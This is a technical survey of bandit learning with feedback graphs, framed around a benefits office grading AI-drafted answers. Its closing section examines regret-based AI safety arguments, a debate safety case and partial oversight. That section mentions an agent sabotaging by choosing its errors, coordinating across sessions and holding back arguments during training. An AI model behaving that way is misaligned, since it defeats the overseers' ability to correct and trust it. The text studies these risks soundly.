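The learner can also try to reduce the link error, as Castiglioni and colleagues do in their pricing problem. The figures here are for a million rounds and leave out constants and logarithms. The learner first spends about 4,000 rounds on a coarse search that rules out clearly bad prices. It then spends about 250,000 rounds measuring the differences between linked prices, using only prices within about 0.06 of the best, which brings ε down to about 0.016. It relies on the links in the remaining rounds. The regret is of order $T^{7/10}$,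 or about 15,800, compared with $T^{3/4}$, or about 31,600, for earlier methods.

The office could similarly have experts grade both answers for some requests, calculate the average difference and correct the borrowed verdicts by that amount. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 400 requests is typically within 0.01 of the true average. The correction holds only while the average difference stays the same.

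Regret can also grow linearly with the number of rounds, T, in models without a graph. In linear bandits, the learner uses a linear formula to predict each action's reward from its features. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) cites earlier regret bounds that contain a term proportional to εT when the formula can be off by up to ε for any action. It studies a milder condition, in which the error for each action is at most a fixed share of that action's gap to the best one. With a share of 30 percent, an action that is 0.10 worse than the best looks at least 0.07 worse, and the formula is exact for the best action, so the best action still looks best. For the office, link errors on clearly bad answers therefore matter little, but errors among the two or three best can change its choice.

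### Similar averages with true observations

Qi and colleagues link actions whose average losses differ by less than a set amount d. Choosing an action reveals the actual losses of all the others linked to it, so the learner never has to infer them.

Since no action in such a graph has three neighbours that are all unlinked from one another, the independence number α lies between the domination number γ and 2γ. The size of α is also limited because unlinked actions have average losses at least d apart. If d is 0.1 and losses lie between 0 and 1, α is at most 11.

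Qi and colleagues' first algorithm, Double-UCB, uses this structure:

1. Choose actions whose losses have not yet appeared until every action has been observed at least once. The chosen actions have no links between them and serve as representatives.
2. In each later round, pick the representative with the best plausible average, given the uncertainty.
3. Among that representative and its neighbours, play the action with the best plausible average.

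A representative that is not linked to the best action is at least d worse, so the learner soon stops picking it. The neighbourhood that contains the best action has at most two unlinked members, so the main term of the regret bound is $16\sqrt{T}\ln(\sqrt{2}\,T)$, which does not depend on K or α. This term is about 227,000 over a million rounds, which makes the guarantee loose. UCB-N, which ignores the graph when choosing, has the same main term in this model.

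Conservative-UCB changes the third step to play the action with the best average that the learner can be confident of, which favours actions it has observed often. Its regret grows only with ln T, but the bound is proportional to $d/\Delta^2$, where Δ is the smallest gap between any two actions within 2d of the best. With d = 0.1 and Δ = 0.05, the main term is about 9,100 over a million rounds. When many answers are nearly equal, Δ can be so small that the bound is useless. A variant that knows the graph avoids the dependence on Δ, and its main term is half that of Double-UCB.

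No algorithm can guarantee regret below $\sqrt{T}/80$ once T exceeds $1/(4d^2)$. The proof uses actions so close together that every pair is linked. These actions are the hardest to tell apart, and the graph already provides as much information about them as it can.

None of these bounds contains a dT term, because the learner sees true losses. The bounds do not justify grading one answer and copying the verdict to a similar one. Copying would turn d into a link error, and with d = 0.1 this could add 100,000 to the regret over a million rounds.

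The paper warns that its two new algorithms may fail on ordinary feedback graphs. If the best answer is linked only to a very bad representative, Double-UCB will discard the representative and never consider the best answer. The same could happen with the office's groups, even when an expert scores all eight answers, because one badly worded answer may have a much higher average loss than others that give the same advice.

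### Links that sometimes fail

A link can be accurate but work only some of the time. For example, an expert may score the rest of a group only when the queue is short. In *Learning on the Edge*, Esposito, van der Hoeven and colleagues (2022) study graphs in which each link appears at random in each round, independently of the losses and with its own fixed probability. The learner doesn't know these probabilities and sees only the losses that arrive.

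A link that appears with probability q takes 1/q rounds, on average, to deliver one observation. As with noisy links, the learner has to choose a cutoff, because rare links are slow to use but discarding them leaves a sparser graph. Let $\alpha_q$ and $\delta_q$ be the independence number and the weak domination number of the graph after removing every link with a probability below q. Up to logarithmic factors, the achievable regret is the smaller of

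$$\min_q \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_q}{q}\,T} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_q \left(\frac{\delta_q}{q}\right)^{1/3} T^{2/3}.$$

The first minimum is taken only over cutoffs that leave a strongly observable graph, and the second only over those that leave every action observable. The paper also proves matching lower bounds. If some action is unobservable even at a very low cutoff, of order $K^3/T$, regret grows in proportion to $T$.

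Suppose an expert under scheme A always grades the answer that went out, but scores each of the other seven only half the time. Then $\alpha_q/q$ is 5/0.5 = 10 and the rate is about 3,200, compared with 2,240 for reliable links. Below a probability of 1/8, the links no longer improve this rate. Unreliable links are less of a problem than noisy ones, because a link that works half the time doubles the number of observations needed, while a noisy link of weight 0.5 roughly quadruples it.

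Rare observations can change the class of the graph. Suppose an outside auditor grades a random 10 percent of the unread answers in scheme B at no cost to the office. Each unread answer then has a self-loop with probability 0.1, which makes the graph strongly observable at that cutoff. The rate is √(40/0.1 × T), or 20,000 over a million requests. This is slightly worse than the 17,100 from paid reviews, but it grows more slowly and becomes better after about 2.6 million requests. If the auditor grades only 1 percent, it becomes better only after about 2.6 billion requests.

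Esposito and colleagues' algorithm, EdgeCatcher, first plays every action in turn and counts how often each link appears. It stops when the number of rounds spent this way reaches the regret expected from the estimated graph. It then repeats each choice for a block of rounds and passes the average observed losses to Exp3.G. Each block is long enough for every link the algorithm kept to appear at least once with high probability. With a cutoff of 0.5, a block in scheme A would last about 140 requests. The explicit bound for this second stage is far above a million in the example, which is too high to be useful to the office.

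The learner can do better if it finds out after each round which links worked, including those of actions it didn't choose. Suppose each of the 40 answers reveals only its own loss, and the office's records keep the grades of one kind of answer only 1 percent of the time. EdgeCatcher's rate is √(40/0.01 × T), or about 63,000, because it depends on the worst link. A second algorithm's rate depends on the sum of the expected number of rounds until each link works. That number is 1 for each of the 39 reliable answers and 100 for the other, so the rate is √(139 T), or about 11,800.

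When all links between different actions appear with the same probability q and the learner always sees its own loss, the best regret is of order $\sqrt{T/q}$, regardless of K. *Online learning with Erdős-Rényi side-observation graphs* (2026) gives an algorithm for this case that does not require the exact graph.

### Links that change or stay hidden

The links may also change from one request to the next. For example, different experts may be able to score different groups. What the learner can achieve depends on when it finds out about the links:

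| When the learner sees the links | Strongly observable graphs | Weakly observable graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | $\sqrt{\alpha T}$ | $\delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| After choosing | $\sqrt{\alpha T}$ | $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Never, and they are independent of losses from a fixed distribution | $\sqrt{\alpha T}$ | $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Never, and they may depend on the losses | $\sqrt{KT}$ if every action always reveals its own loss, otherwise $T$ | $T$ |

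All rates leave out logarithmic factors. In the first two rows, α and δ are averages over the rounds.

Alon and colleagues derived the rates for graphs that the learner sees before or after choosing. With strongly observable graphs, the timing makes no difference because Exp3.G uses the links only to update its estimates. With weakly observable graphs, the learner has to explore a set of actions that covers the others, and it can pick a small set only if it sees the graph first. In their worst case, one action's loss is visible from only one other action, and that other action changes every round. δ is 1 throughout, but the learner has to guess which action to play and is usually wrong, so the best it can do is explore all K actions equally.

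In scheme B, K is 80, so the worst-case rate is about 43,100 when links are shown late, compared with 17,100 when δ is 5 and the office knows the links beforehand. If a review always reveals at least the loss of the reviewed answer, exploring only the 40 review actions lowers the rate for late links to 34,200, which is no better than having no sharing. Telling the program which expert is on duty before it chooses would halve that rate.

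Cohen, Hazan and Koren (2016), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs*, study a learner that never sees the graph, only the losses that its choice reveals. In their example of an online seller, a buyer who accepts a price would also have accepted any lower one, but the complete graph would reveal the most that the buyer was willing to pay. Exp3.G and Exp3-IX cannot work with hidden links because they need to know every action that would have revealed a loss.

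If the losses come from a fixed distribution and are independent of the links, this hardly matters. Cohen and colleagues use an elimination method that works in passes, each collecting one loss for every remaining candidate. Within a pass, it plays a random candidate, crosses off all the candidates whose losses it sees, and repeats with the rest until all are crossed off. In scheme A each play crosses off a whole group, so a pass takes five requests even though the program is never given the groups. The method also works when the links change every round, as long as α stays small.

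If the links can depend on the losses, however, hidden links may give the learner no advantage over bandit feedback. In Cohen and colleagues' proof, all answers but one are wrong half the time, and the remaining answer is wrong slightly less often, say 45 percent of the time. When another answer goes out, the link to the better answer always works if the better answer would have been wrong, but works only 82 percent of the time if it would have been right. Links to the ordinary answers work 90 percent of the time in either case. The office then sees the following when it sends some other answer:

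| | Recorded as wrong | Recorded as right | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Each ordinary answer | 45% | 45% | 10% |

The records are identical, so the only way to find the better answer is to send it. Regret is then of order $\sqrt{KT}$, even though nearly all links work in any given round and α is at most 9 with high probability.

Without guaranteed self-loops, the result is worse. Suppose one reply always has a loss of 1/2. Whichever reply the office sends, the second reply is recorded as right 3/8 of the time and wrong 3/8 of the time, and is missing from the records in the remaining quarter. If it is right in all the missing cases, it is wrong only 3/8 of the time overall and is the better choice. If it is wrong in all of them, it is wrong 5/8 of the time and is the worse choice. The office cannot tell these two situations apart from what it sees,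 so its regret is at least T/16 in one of them, or 62,500 over a million requests. This happens with only two actions and a graph that is strongly observable in every round.

An office can create this problem without any adversary. If experts comment on a related answer only when they notice something wrong with it, whether a comment is missing depends on the loss. A program that treats comments as missing at random will then overestimate how often related answers are wrong. The office can avoid this by having experts record every answer they checked, including the ones they found correct. It should also choose which related answers the experts will score before they read any of them, so that what they find can't affect which losses are missing.

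## Handling new prompts and outputs that never repeat

The theory so far assumes a fixed list of K actions whose losses the learner can compare over many rounds. A language model, however, rarely writes the same reply twice. If every reply counted as a separate action, K would be at least T, and the bandit rate of $\sqrt{KT}$ would guarantee nothing. Regret would also compare the learner with sending every claimant the same letter word for word, which is a poor standard.

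The forty-answer example avoids the problem by treating each kind of answer as an action. An office can also choose among policies, which are rules that pick a kind of answer for each request. It can use a model to predict losses from the text of the prompt, or add actions to the list as new answers appear.

### Policies as actions

Suppose the office sorts its requests into ten types. A policy assigns one of the 40 kinds of answer to each type, so there are $40^{10}$ (about $10^{16}$) policies. Grading one answer reveals the loss of every policy that would have sent the same answer to that request. Under scheme A, where experts judge every answer, it also reveals the losses of policies that would have sent another answer from the same group. So the independence number of the graph on policies is at most 5, however many policies there are.

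The bound depends on the length of the list only through its logarithm. For exponential weights under scheme A, the bound for a million requests rises from about 8,600 to about 27,200. In return, the learner competes with the best answer for each type of request instead of a single answer for all types. The program doesn't have to store $10^{16}$ weights, because running a separate copy of the algorithm for each type gives the same result.

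This works only if each type comes up often. If every prompt were its own type, a million prompts would need a million copies, each with one round to learn from.

### Predicting losses from the prompt

In a *contextual bandit*, the learner sees some information about the round, called the context, before it chooses. Here the context is the prompt. Zhang, Vrousgou and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Contextual Bandits with Feedback Graphs*, combine this with a feedback graph in an algorithm called SquareCB.G. Each round has four steps:

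1. Read the prompt and the graph, and use a regression model to predict the loss of every action.
2. Turn the predictions into probabilities, taking account of what each action would reveal.
3. Draw an action, play it and record the losses it reveals.
4. Train the regression model on those losses.

In the second step, the algorithm considers every possible list $v$ of true losses and every action $i^*$ that might be best. If $\hat f_j$ is the predicted loss of action $j$, it picks the probabilities $p$ that minimise the largest possible value of

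$$\sum_i p_i v_i - v_{i^*} - \frac{\gamma}{4} \sum_i p_i \sum_{j:\, i \to j} (\hat f_j - v_j)^2.$$

The first two terms are the regret in this round if the true losses are $v$. The last term measures how wrong the predictions would be on the losses the learner expects to see. Regret is more acceptable when it comes with large visible errors, because the learner can learn from them. The constant γ sets how much visible error offsets a given amount of regret. Standard software can solve the problem, and for some graphs the solution has a simple formula.

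One of these graphs is apple tasting, the choice between using an answer unread and sending the request to an expert. If the model predicts that the expert is at least as good a choice, the learner always sends the request to the expert. Otherwise it does so with probability 2/(4 + γ × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two predicted losses. With γ = 270, a gap of 0.3 gives a 2.4 percent chance of review and a gap of 0.02 gives 21 percent. When the unread answer has the lower predicted loss, the office therefore reviews more often if the gap is small.

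The regret bound has two parts. One is T times the worst value of the expression above. The other is γR/4, where R is the regression model's total squared error minus that of the best model in its class. For strongly observable graphs, the worst value is about α/γ. For weakly observable graphs it is about $\sqrt{\delta/\gamma}$, plus a smaller term. Choosing γ to balance the two parts gives regret of order

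$$
\begin{cases}
\sqrt{\alpha T R} & \text{if the graphs are strongly observable,}\\
\delta^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}R^{1/3} + \sqrt{\tilde\alpha T R} & \text{if they are weakly observable,}
\end{cases}
$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\tilde\alpha$ is the independence number among the actions with self-loops. These are the rates for a fixed list of actions, multiplied by a factor for learning the model. The number of different prompts does not appear, although the learner now competes with the best answer to every single prompt.

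With N candidate models, a standard method keeps R to order ln N. For a million candidates, ln N is about 13.8, so the rate over a million requests is about 8,300 for scheme A and about 49,000 for scheme B, where the office either sends an answer unread or pays for a review.

R can also grow with the number of losses that each round reveals. If it grew in proportion, groups of eight would save nothing under scheme A, because α would fall by a factor of eight while R rose by the same factor. This could happen if the eight grades shared the same chance errors, so that the model learned little more from eight grades than from one.

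In experiments on a text-classification benchmark, SquareCB.G did best with full information and worst with bandit feedback. A clique without self-loops, in which each action reveals every loss but its own, closed much of the gap. On random graphs, the algorithm also beat a version that trained on the same losses but ignored the graph when choosing actions. Its advantage was largest early on, when the regression model had little data.

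### When the model class misses the truth

These guarantees assume *realisability*, meaning that some model in the class gives the exact average loss of every action for every prompt. The prompts and graphs can follow any pattern, but the relation between a prompt and its average losses must stay fixed.

This assumption can fail in at least two ways. First, a change in the appeal rules changes the right answer to the same prompt, unless the context includes the date or the rule in force. Second, the model may be unable to detect a decisive detail. If its embedding of the prompt barely distinguishes a 25-day-old decision from a 35-day-old one, it will predict nearly the same loss for a letter that is right in one case and wrong in the other. More reviews will not correct this error, because it comes from the limits of what the model can represent.

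The problem is more serious when predictions also replace observations. Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, study a program that sends each prompt to one of K language models. It sees the true reward only for the model it chose. For m related models it receives predicted rewards from a system trained on past data, which plays much the same role as a learned judge. Their first algorithm estimates how far the predictions for each model are off on average, corrects for this, and trains on true and predicted rewards together. If rewards depend linearly on D features of the prompt, its regret is of order

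$$\sqrt{\frac{D K T \ln(T/D)}{m+1}} + \varepsilon K \sqrt{\frac{T}{m+1}},$$

where ε limits the random error in the predictions. With three predicted rewards per round, the first term is half as large as it would be without them. The second term dominates if $\varepsilon^2 K$ exceeds $D\ln(T/D)$, which requires many models and few features.

The bound has no term of order εT, unlike the bound for consistent link errors, because it relies on the assumption that each prediction is off by a fixed amount per model, plus an error that averages zero. A predictor that overrates a model on legal questions and underrates it on medical ones breaks that assumption. As a safeguard, a second algorithm combines the first with an ordinary learner that uses only true rewards, and gives more weight to whichever is doing better. Its regret is roughly the smaller of their two regrets. On routing benchmarks,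 these methods achieved better trade-offs between accuracy and cost than standard bandit algorithms.

SquareCB.G needs the graph before it chooses, so the links may need predicting too, for example when experts score the rest of a group only if the request is simple. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Contextual Bandits with Uninformed Feedback Graphs*, train a second model to estimate from the prompt how likely each link is to work. They found that this model should learn with logarithmic loss rather than squared loss. Squared loss penalises mistaking a 1 percent chance for 2 percent and mistaking 50 percent for 51 percent equally, while logarithmic loss penalises the first mistake about 16 times as heavily as the second. This matters because a learner that overestimates a rare link will rely on reviews that hardly ever arrive.

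The regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{\alpha T}$, multiplied by a factor for the harder of the two prediction tasks. If the learner sees only the links of the action it chose, $\alpha$ is the largest independence number that the class of graph models allows. If it sees the whole graph after each round, the bound depends on the graphs that actually occur. In both cases, the class of graph models must contain the true link probabilities.

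### One review for several types of claimant

A review can also inform other prompts directly, without a regression model. Suppose an expert records which exceptions a letter covers, and the office knows which exceptions matter to each type of claimant. The office can then work out how good the letter would have been for every type. This is called *cross-learning*. An auction is a clearer example, because a bidder who learns what a bid would have won can calculate the profit for any value of the item.

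*Stochastic contextual bandits with graph feedback* (Wen, Han and Zhou, 2024) shows that α can then understate the difficulty, even though each review reveals more. With many types of prompt, the regret depends on the *maximum acyclic subgraph number*, which is the size of the largest set of actions whose links form no cycle, ignoring self-loops. This number equals α if all links run both ways. But if there are eight nested answers and each reveals all the shorter ones, the links form no cycle, so the number is 8 while α is 1.

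The order of the requests explains the difference. Suppose the first claimants all need one of the shortest answers, the next all need slightly longer ones, and so on. Sending short answers teaches the learner nothing about longer ones, so what it learns in one period doesn't help in the next. It could learn about every answer at once by sending the longest ones from the start, but these would be bad answers for the early claimants, and in a long run they would add more regret than the early learning saves.

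For M types of prompt, the exact quantity is $\beta_M$. To compute it, choose a set of unlinked actions for each type, so that no action in an earlier set reveals one in a later set. $\beta_M$ is the largest total number of actions that such sets can contain, and the regret is at least of order $\sqrt{\beta_M T}$ once T exceeds $\beta_M^3$. If scheme A's five groups each consist of eight nested answers, the rates for a million requests are:

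| Types of claimant | $\beta_M$ | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2,240 |
| 2 | 10 | 3,160 |
| 4 | 20 | 4,470 |
| 8 or more | 40 | 6,300 |

With eight types, the rate is as high as for a single type without sharing between answers. If all the answers in a group reveal each other, $\beta_M$ stays at 5 for any number of types. An office that serves varied claimants therefore has more reason to ask its experts for scores in both directions.

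When losses come from fixed distributions, an elimination method attains these rates up to logarithmic factors for both nested answers and two-way links. For some other one-way graphs, the best rate is still unknown.

Weakly observable graphs are simpler. The learner first plays a covering set of actions for about $\delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ rounds, then sends each type of prompt the answer that looks best for it. With full cross-learning, scheme B's rate stays at 17,100 however many types there are. If a review informs only some types, the rate also grows with the cube root of the acyclic subgraph number of a second graph, which links the types. The rate is then about 39,100 for twelve types that share nothing, and about 24,700 if they form three blocks with full sharing inside each.

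### When prompts arrive in random order

Real requests seldom arrive sorted by type. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Cross-Learning Contextual Bandits with Graphical Feedback* (Huang and Huang, 2026) proves that the rate returns to $\sqrt{\alpha T}$ if each prompt is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The number of types then affects the rate only through logarithmic factors. The result covers every strongly observable graph and allows the losses to follow any pattern fixed in advance. The proof checker Lean has verified the main theorem.

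In the nested example with eight or more types, the rate falls from 6,300 to 2,240. Claimants who need long answers now appear throughout the run, and every long answer reveals the shorter ones for everyone else. The learner gets this information without sending anyone an unsuitable letter.

To use an observed loss, the learner has to divide it by the average chance of seeing it across all types of prompt. That average depends on the mix of prompts, which the learner doesn't know. The learner can't simply estimate it from past prompts, because they have already influenced the probabilities being averaged. The algorithm therefore splits the run into stretches, fixes a snapshot of its probabilities for each, and estimates the average from prompts that did not influence the snapshot.

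Huang and Huang simulated nine actions, 1,000 types of prompt and 10,000 rounds, on a graph with an α of 4. The average regret over ten runs was:

| What the algorithm used | Regret |
|---|---|
| Graph and cross-learning | 476 |
| Cross-learning only | 733 |
| Graph only | 2,404 |
| Neither | 2,583 |

Each type came up only about ten times, so sharing across prompts helped far more than sharing across actions. As α rose from 1 to 8, the combined method's regret rose from 268 to 694, close to the 724 for cross-learning alone.

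The result requires the true loss for every type, so guesses about how well a letter would suit other claimants are not enough. Huang and Huang leave open whether the result extends to weakly observable, unknown or changing graphs.

### Routing between a weak and a strong model

Balagopalan and colleagues extend partial monitoring, where the learner sees only a signal about a hidden outcome, to rounds that come with a prompt. Their main example is apple tasting with two language models. The weak one answers every prompt at negligible cost, and the service either sends that answer or pays for one from the strong model, which counts as correct:

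| Action | Loss if the weak answer is right | Loss if it is wrong | What the service learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the weak answer | 0 | w | nothing |
| Query the strong model | 1 | 1 | whether the weak answer was right |

The penalty w is greater than 1. Querying is better when the weak answer is wrong with probability above 1/w, so the service needs a model that estimates this probability from the prompt. As in SquareCB.G, the guarantees require the class of models to contain the true one. The algorithm turns the estimates into predicted losses and then explores by one of two rules.

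*ε-greedy* exploration suits hard games, in which comparing two good actions may require playing a third, worse one. It plays the action with the lowest predicted loss most of the time and spreads a small probability evenly over all the actions. Its regret grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$.

*Inverse gap weighting* suits easy games, in which the feedback from two neighbouring actions is enough to compare them. With k actions, any action $a$ other than the best-looking one, $b$, has probability

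$$p_a = \frac{1}{k + \kappa(\hat\ell_a - \hat\ell_b)},$$

and $b$ gets the rest. The hats mark predicted losses, and a larger κ means less exploration. Suppose the program can send a draft, withhold it or ask an expert for a fee of 0.4, and the draft has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The predicted losses are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4. With κ = 100, the program asks in 3.0 percent of such cases, withholds in 1.2 percent and sends in the remaining 95.8 percent.

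This rule keeps the regret to order $\sqrt{T}$, even though its formula does not depend on which actions give feedback. In an easy game, the learner can compare any action with the best-looking one through a chain of neighbouring actions with decreasing predicted losses. Here the chain from withholding to sending passes through asking. The rule plays each action along the chain at least as often as the first, so the learner gets the feedback it needs without extra exploration.

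### The two experiments

For the routing experiment, Balagopalan and colleagues used 12,648 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was the weak model and Llama-2-13B-Chat the strong one. A weak answer counted as wrong if it differed from the strong model's answer, regardless of the benchmark's answer key. Each prompt had 138 features, drawn from the weak model's uncertainty, its internal states and an embedding of the prompt. The researchers tried nine penalties between 1.8 and 3.3, with 20 random orders of the questions for each. A query is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 56 percent at the lowest penalty and 30 percent at the highest.

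Inverse gap weighting had a lower average cost than CBPSide, an earlier method based on confidence intervals, both with a linear model and with a model made of decision trees. The version with trees also beat a method based on Thompson sampling, and it had the best trade-off between agreement with the strong model and the number of queries. A simpler approach did surprisingly well. It queried the strong model for an initial period, about 540 questions at the standard setting, then fitted a model and never updated it. In theory, this approach eventually falls behind, but 12,648 questions were too few to show a clear difference.

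The second experiment used an artificial version of the game of sending, withholding and asking. Each of its 3,000 rounds had ten random features, and the right label depended on whether a weighted average of them reached 0.5. Across five fees from 0.1 to 0.45 and 20 repetitions, inverse gap weighting always beat CBPSide and the method with a single initial period. It performed about as well as a randomised version of CBPSide, which needs more computation.

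The researchers tuned every method on the same runs they used to compare the methods, so a real service would probably do worse. Both experiments use easy games, while Scheme B resembles a hard one, for which the paper gives a guarantee but no test. The theory also uses one table of losses for all prompts, although a wrong deadline may harm one claimant far more than another.

### Lists that grow

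An office may keep a library of answers and add to it over time, so it must choose from a growing set. Question-and-answer websites do the same when they decide which answer to show first. Qi and colleagues study an extreme case in which a new action arrives in every round and the learner competes with the best action available so far. UCB-N, the confidence-bound method for feedback graphs, fails here because it tries every new action at least once, which leaves no rounds for any other action.

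They adapt Double-UCB and Conservative-UCB to their earlier model of similar actions, in which linked actions have average losses less than d apart. A new action with no link to an existing representative becomes a representative itself. The two algorithms differ in how they treat new actions within the neighbourhood of the representative they pick.

The first algorithm, Double-UCB-BL, favours actions with few observations, so it tries each newcomer in the neighbourhood it has picked. Its regret grows linearly if the averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because new actions slightly worse than the best keep arriving and the algorithm keeps trying them. With d = 0.1, this adds at least about 2,250 to the regret over a million rounds, and ten times as much over ten million. The regret is also linear if good actions become steadily rarer towards the top of the range. If the averages follow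 a normal distribution, near-best newcomers are so rare that the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

The second algorithm, Conservative-UCB-BL, waits to play a new action until that action has a proven record. The algorithm can build this record without playing the action, because playing any action also reveals the true losses of its neighbours. Its regret grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt{T}$ for all three distributions. In simulations it did well in each case, while the first algorithm's regret grew linearly for the two distributions where theory predicts this. The guarantee is loose, however, with a main term of nearly 600,000 over a million rounds.

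The guarantee also weakens each time the best action changes. If the averages are independent draws from one distribution, the new action in round t is the best so far with probability 1/t, so the best action changes only about 14 times in a million rounds. An AI system that improves steadily would produce new best answers much more often.

To use these algorithms, an office would have to know, before anyone grades a new answer, which existing answers have a similar average loss. Qi and colleagues also give versions that discover the links between similar answers by periodically playing actions whose losses have not yet been observed.

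Sometimes a list grows because the learner divides a range more finely. In another experiment with SquareCB.G, the actions were stock levels, and choosing one revealed the losses of all lower levels. Since α is 1 for any number of levels, the algorithm could use about $\sqrt{t}$ of them by round t, or 1,000 after a million rounds. A version that ignored the graph could use only about $t^{1/3}$, or 100, and did consistently worse. An office could divide the range of lengths for a nested answer more finely in the same way.

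A growing list of answers helps only if the answers can be reused. When a reply fits only one claimant and nobody will send it again, its grade can improve later replies only through what they share, such as the type of reply or the features that a regression model uses.

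## What a low-regret guarantee covers and what it leaves out

People also use regret bounds to argue that an AI system is safe to deploy. If training keeps correcting the system and no single output can do much harm, the total harm from its mistakes should grow more slowly than the number of outputs. This argument depends on several assumptions, most of which are harder to justify when experts review only a few outputs.

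### When no single decision matters much

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a situation *low-stakes* if a few bad decisions do little harm, so that only the average quality of decisions over a long period matters. Two quantities make this precise: ρ, the most that one decision can change the value of the whole outcome, and the latency k, the number of decisions the system makes before it has trained on their results. Over T decisions, the system should come within order $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ of the value that an aligned system (one that does what its overseers want) would have achieved.

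The argument compares the two systems one decision at a time. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the outcome if the system outputs $y$ in round $t$ and then behaves like an aligned system for the rest of the run. Write $y_t$ for the actual output and $y_t^*$ for the aligned one. An aligned system that takes over after $y_t$ would next output $y_{t+1}^*$, so $U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. The total shortfall is therefore a sum of shortfalls from single rounds:

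$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\bigr).$$

Each term is at most ρ and can serve as a training loss. If the losses are convex and the system trains after every decision, the usual training method, gradient descent, keeps the sum to order $\rho\sqrt{T}$. Neural network losses aren't convex. Christiano expects a similar result for them if training can find an aligned system at all, but has no proof.

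Latency can make the bound useless. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding model that the company trains on users' responses, with a new version as often as every five hours. If the benefits office updated its learner every five hours and handled a million requests a year, k would be about 570. With ρ equal to one completely wrong answer, $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ is about 570,000, so more than half of the answers could be wrong. For losses fixed in advance, the office can do better by running k copies of its learner in turn, so that each copy gets its feedback before it chooses again. Each copy has a regret of order $\sqrt{T/k}$, so the total is of order $\sqrt{kT}$, or about 24,000.

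The argument also assumes a perfect training objective, meaning that training can measure $U_t$ exactly. But $U_t$ includes everything that follows from an output, even years later, while an expert who grades a letter sees only the letter.

### A safety case that relies on online training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds on Christiano's argument. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does research for an AI company. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for example for 12 hours at a time, and sends back a report. The developers then reset the datacentre.

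The agent learns through *debate*, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides who wins. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. At that level of play, the agent is wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

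The third claim is the first to involve regret. The developers use debate to evaluate every answer and action during deployment, and they retrain the agent every k steps. This resembles scheme A, in which experts judge every answer, except that the judge is an AI model that imitates human judgement. The evaluations are therefore inferred losses, much like those from a learned judge.

When the judge is imperfect, the bound becomes $\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T$. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors of judgement to average out during training, but systematic errors remain and add to the loss in every round, as a consistent link error does. If ρ and k equal 1 and ε′ is 1 percent, the second term exceeds the first after 10,000 decisions, and more training of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

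The fourth claim depends on how many errors it would take to cause a disaster. If the agent takes 5,000 actions in a session and 0.1 percent of them are bad, developers should expect about five bad ones. They must show that sabotage would take clearly more than that, even if the agent chose its errors to do the most damage. They must also stop sessions from coordinating, because otherwise the errors add up. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. One gap is that nobody knows how to guarantee that the agent isn't holding back good arguments during training.

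*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect systematic errors. On tasks without clear criteria, human judgement can be consistently wrong. Training for approval then removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems that share weights and training data also tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred approved outputs can be much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones. Developers can test judges on questions with known answers, such as mathematics, but good results there may not carry over to harder questions.

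### When experts review only some outputs

*Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, includes the open question of whether an oversight method can keep regret bounded while evaluating only a few of the possible results. The regret theorems suggest a partial answer, though that answer is an inference from the theorems and not a published result about AI safety.

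If sending an output reveals nothing and each review has a cost, the feedback graph is usually weakly observable, and regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. In the forty-answer example, the average excess loss per request over a million requests is about 1.7 percent under scheme B, including the fee the office pays for each review, compared with 0.2 percent under scheme A.

The average regret still tends towards zero, so the low-stakes argument still holds in a weaker form. Scheme B would need about 450 million requests to reach the average that scheme A reaches after one million. A system under partial review therefore needs a longer run or lower stakes to provide the same assurance. This inference applies to a program that chooses from a fixed list of answers, and it gives no bound for a neural network that trains on the same reviews.

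### Low regret among poor answers

Regret measures how much worse the learner does than the best action on the list, which may itself be bad. If all 40 kinds of answer are wrong at least 30 percent of the time, a learner with an average regret of 0.2 percent may still be wrong on 30.2 percent of requests. Christiano's argument has a similar gap. Its benchmark is an aligned system about as capable as the one in use, and if training can't find such a system, low regret against the best system it can find offers little assurance.

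The office should therefore report the error rate as well as the regret. A random sample of 1,000 reviewed answers is enough to estimate a rate of 30 percent to within about 3 percentage points. The office can also improve the benchmark by adding better actions. If experts can write correct replies themselves for a fee of 0.25, that action has a loss of 0.2 on scheme B's scale, so the best action can't lose more than 0.2 per request on average. This helps only if there are enough experts to choose that action often.

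### Rare but grave errors

The average can be very low even when some errors are disastrous. The UK AISI agenda notes that with online training "single errors could still occur". Suppose that wrongly stopping a claimant's payments is 10,000 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. On a scale from 0 to 1, the office has to give the grave error a loss of 1 and the ordinary one a loss of 0.0001. Scheme A's rate, a regret of 2,240, then allows for 2,240 grave errors.

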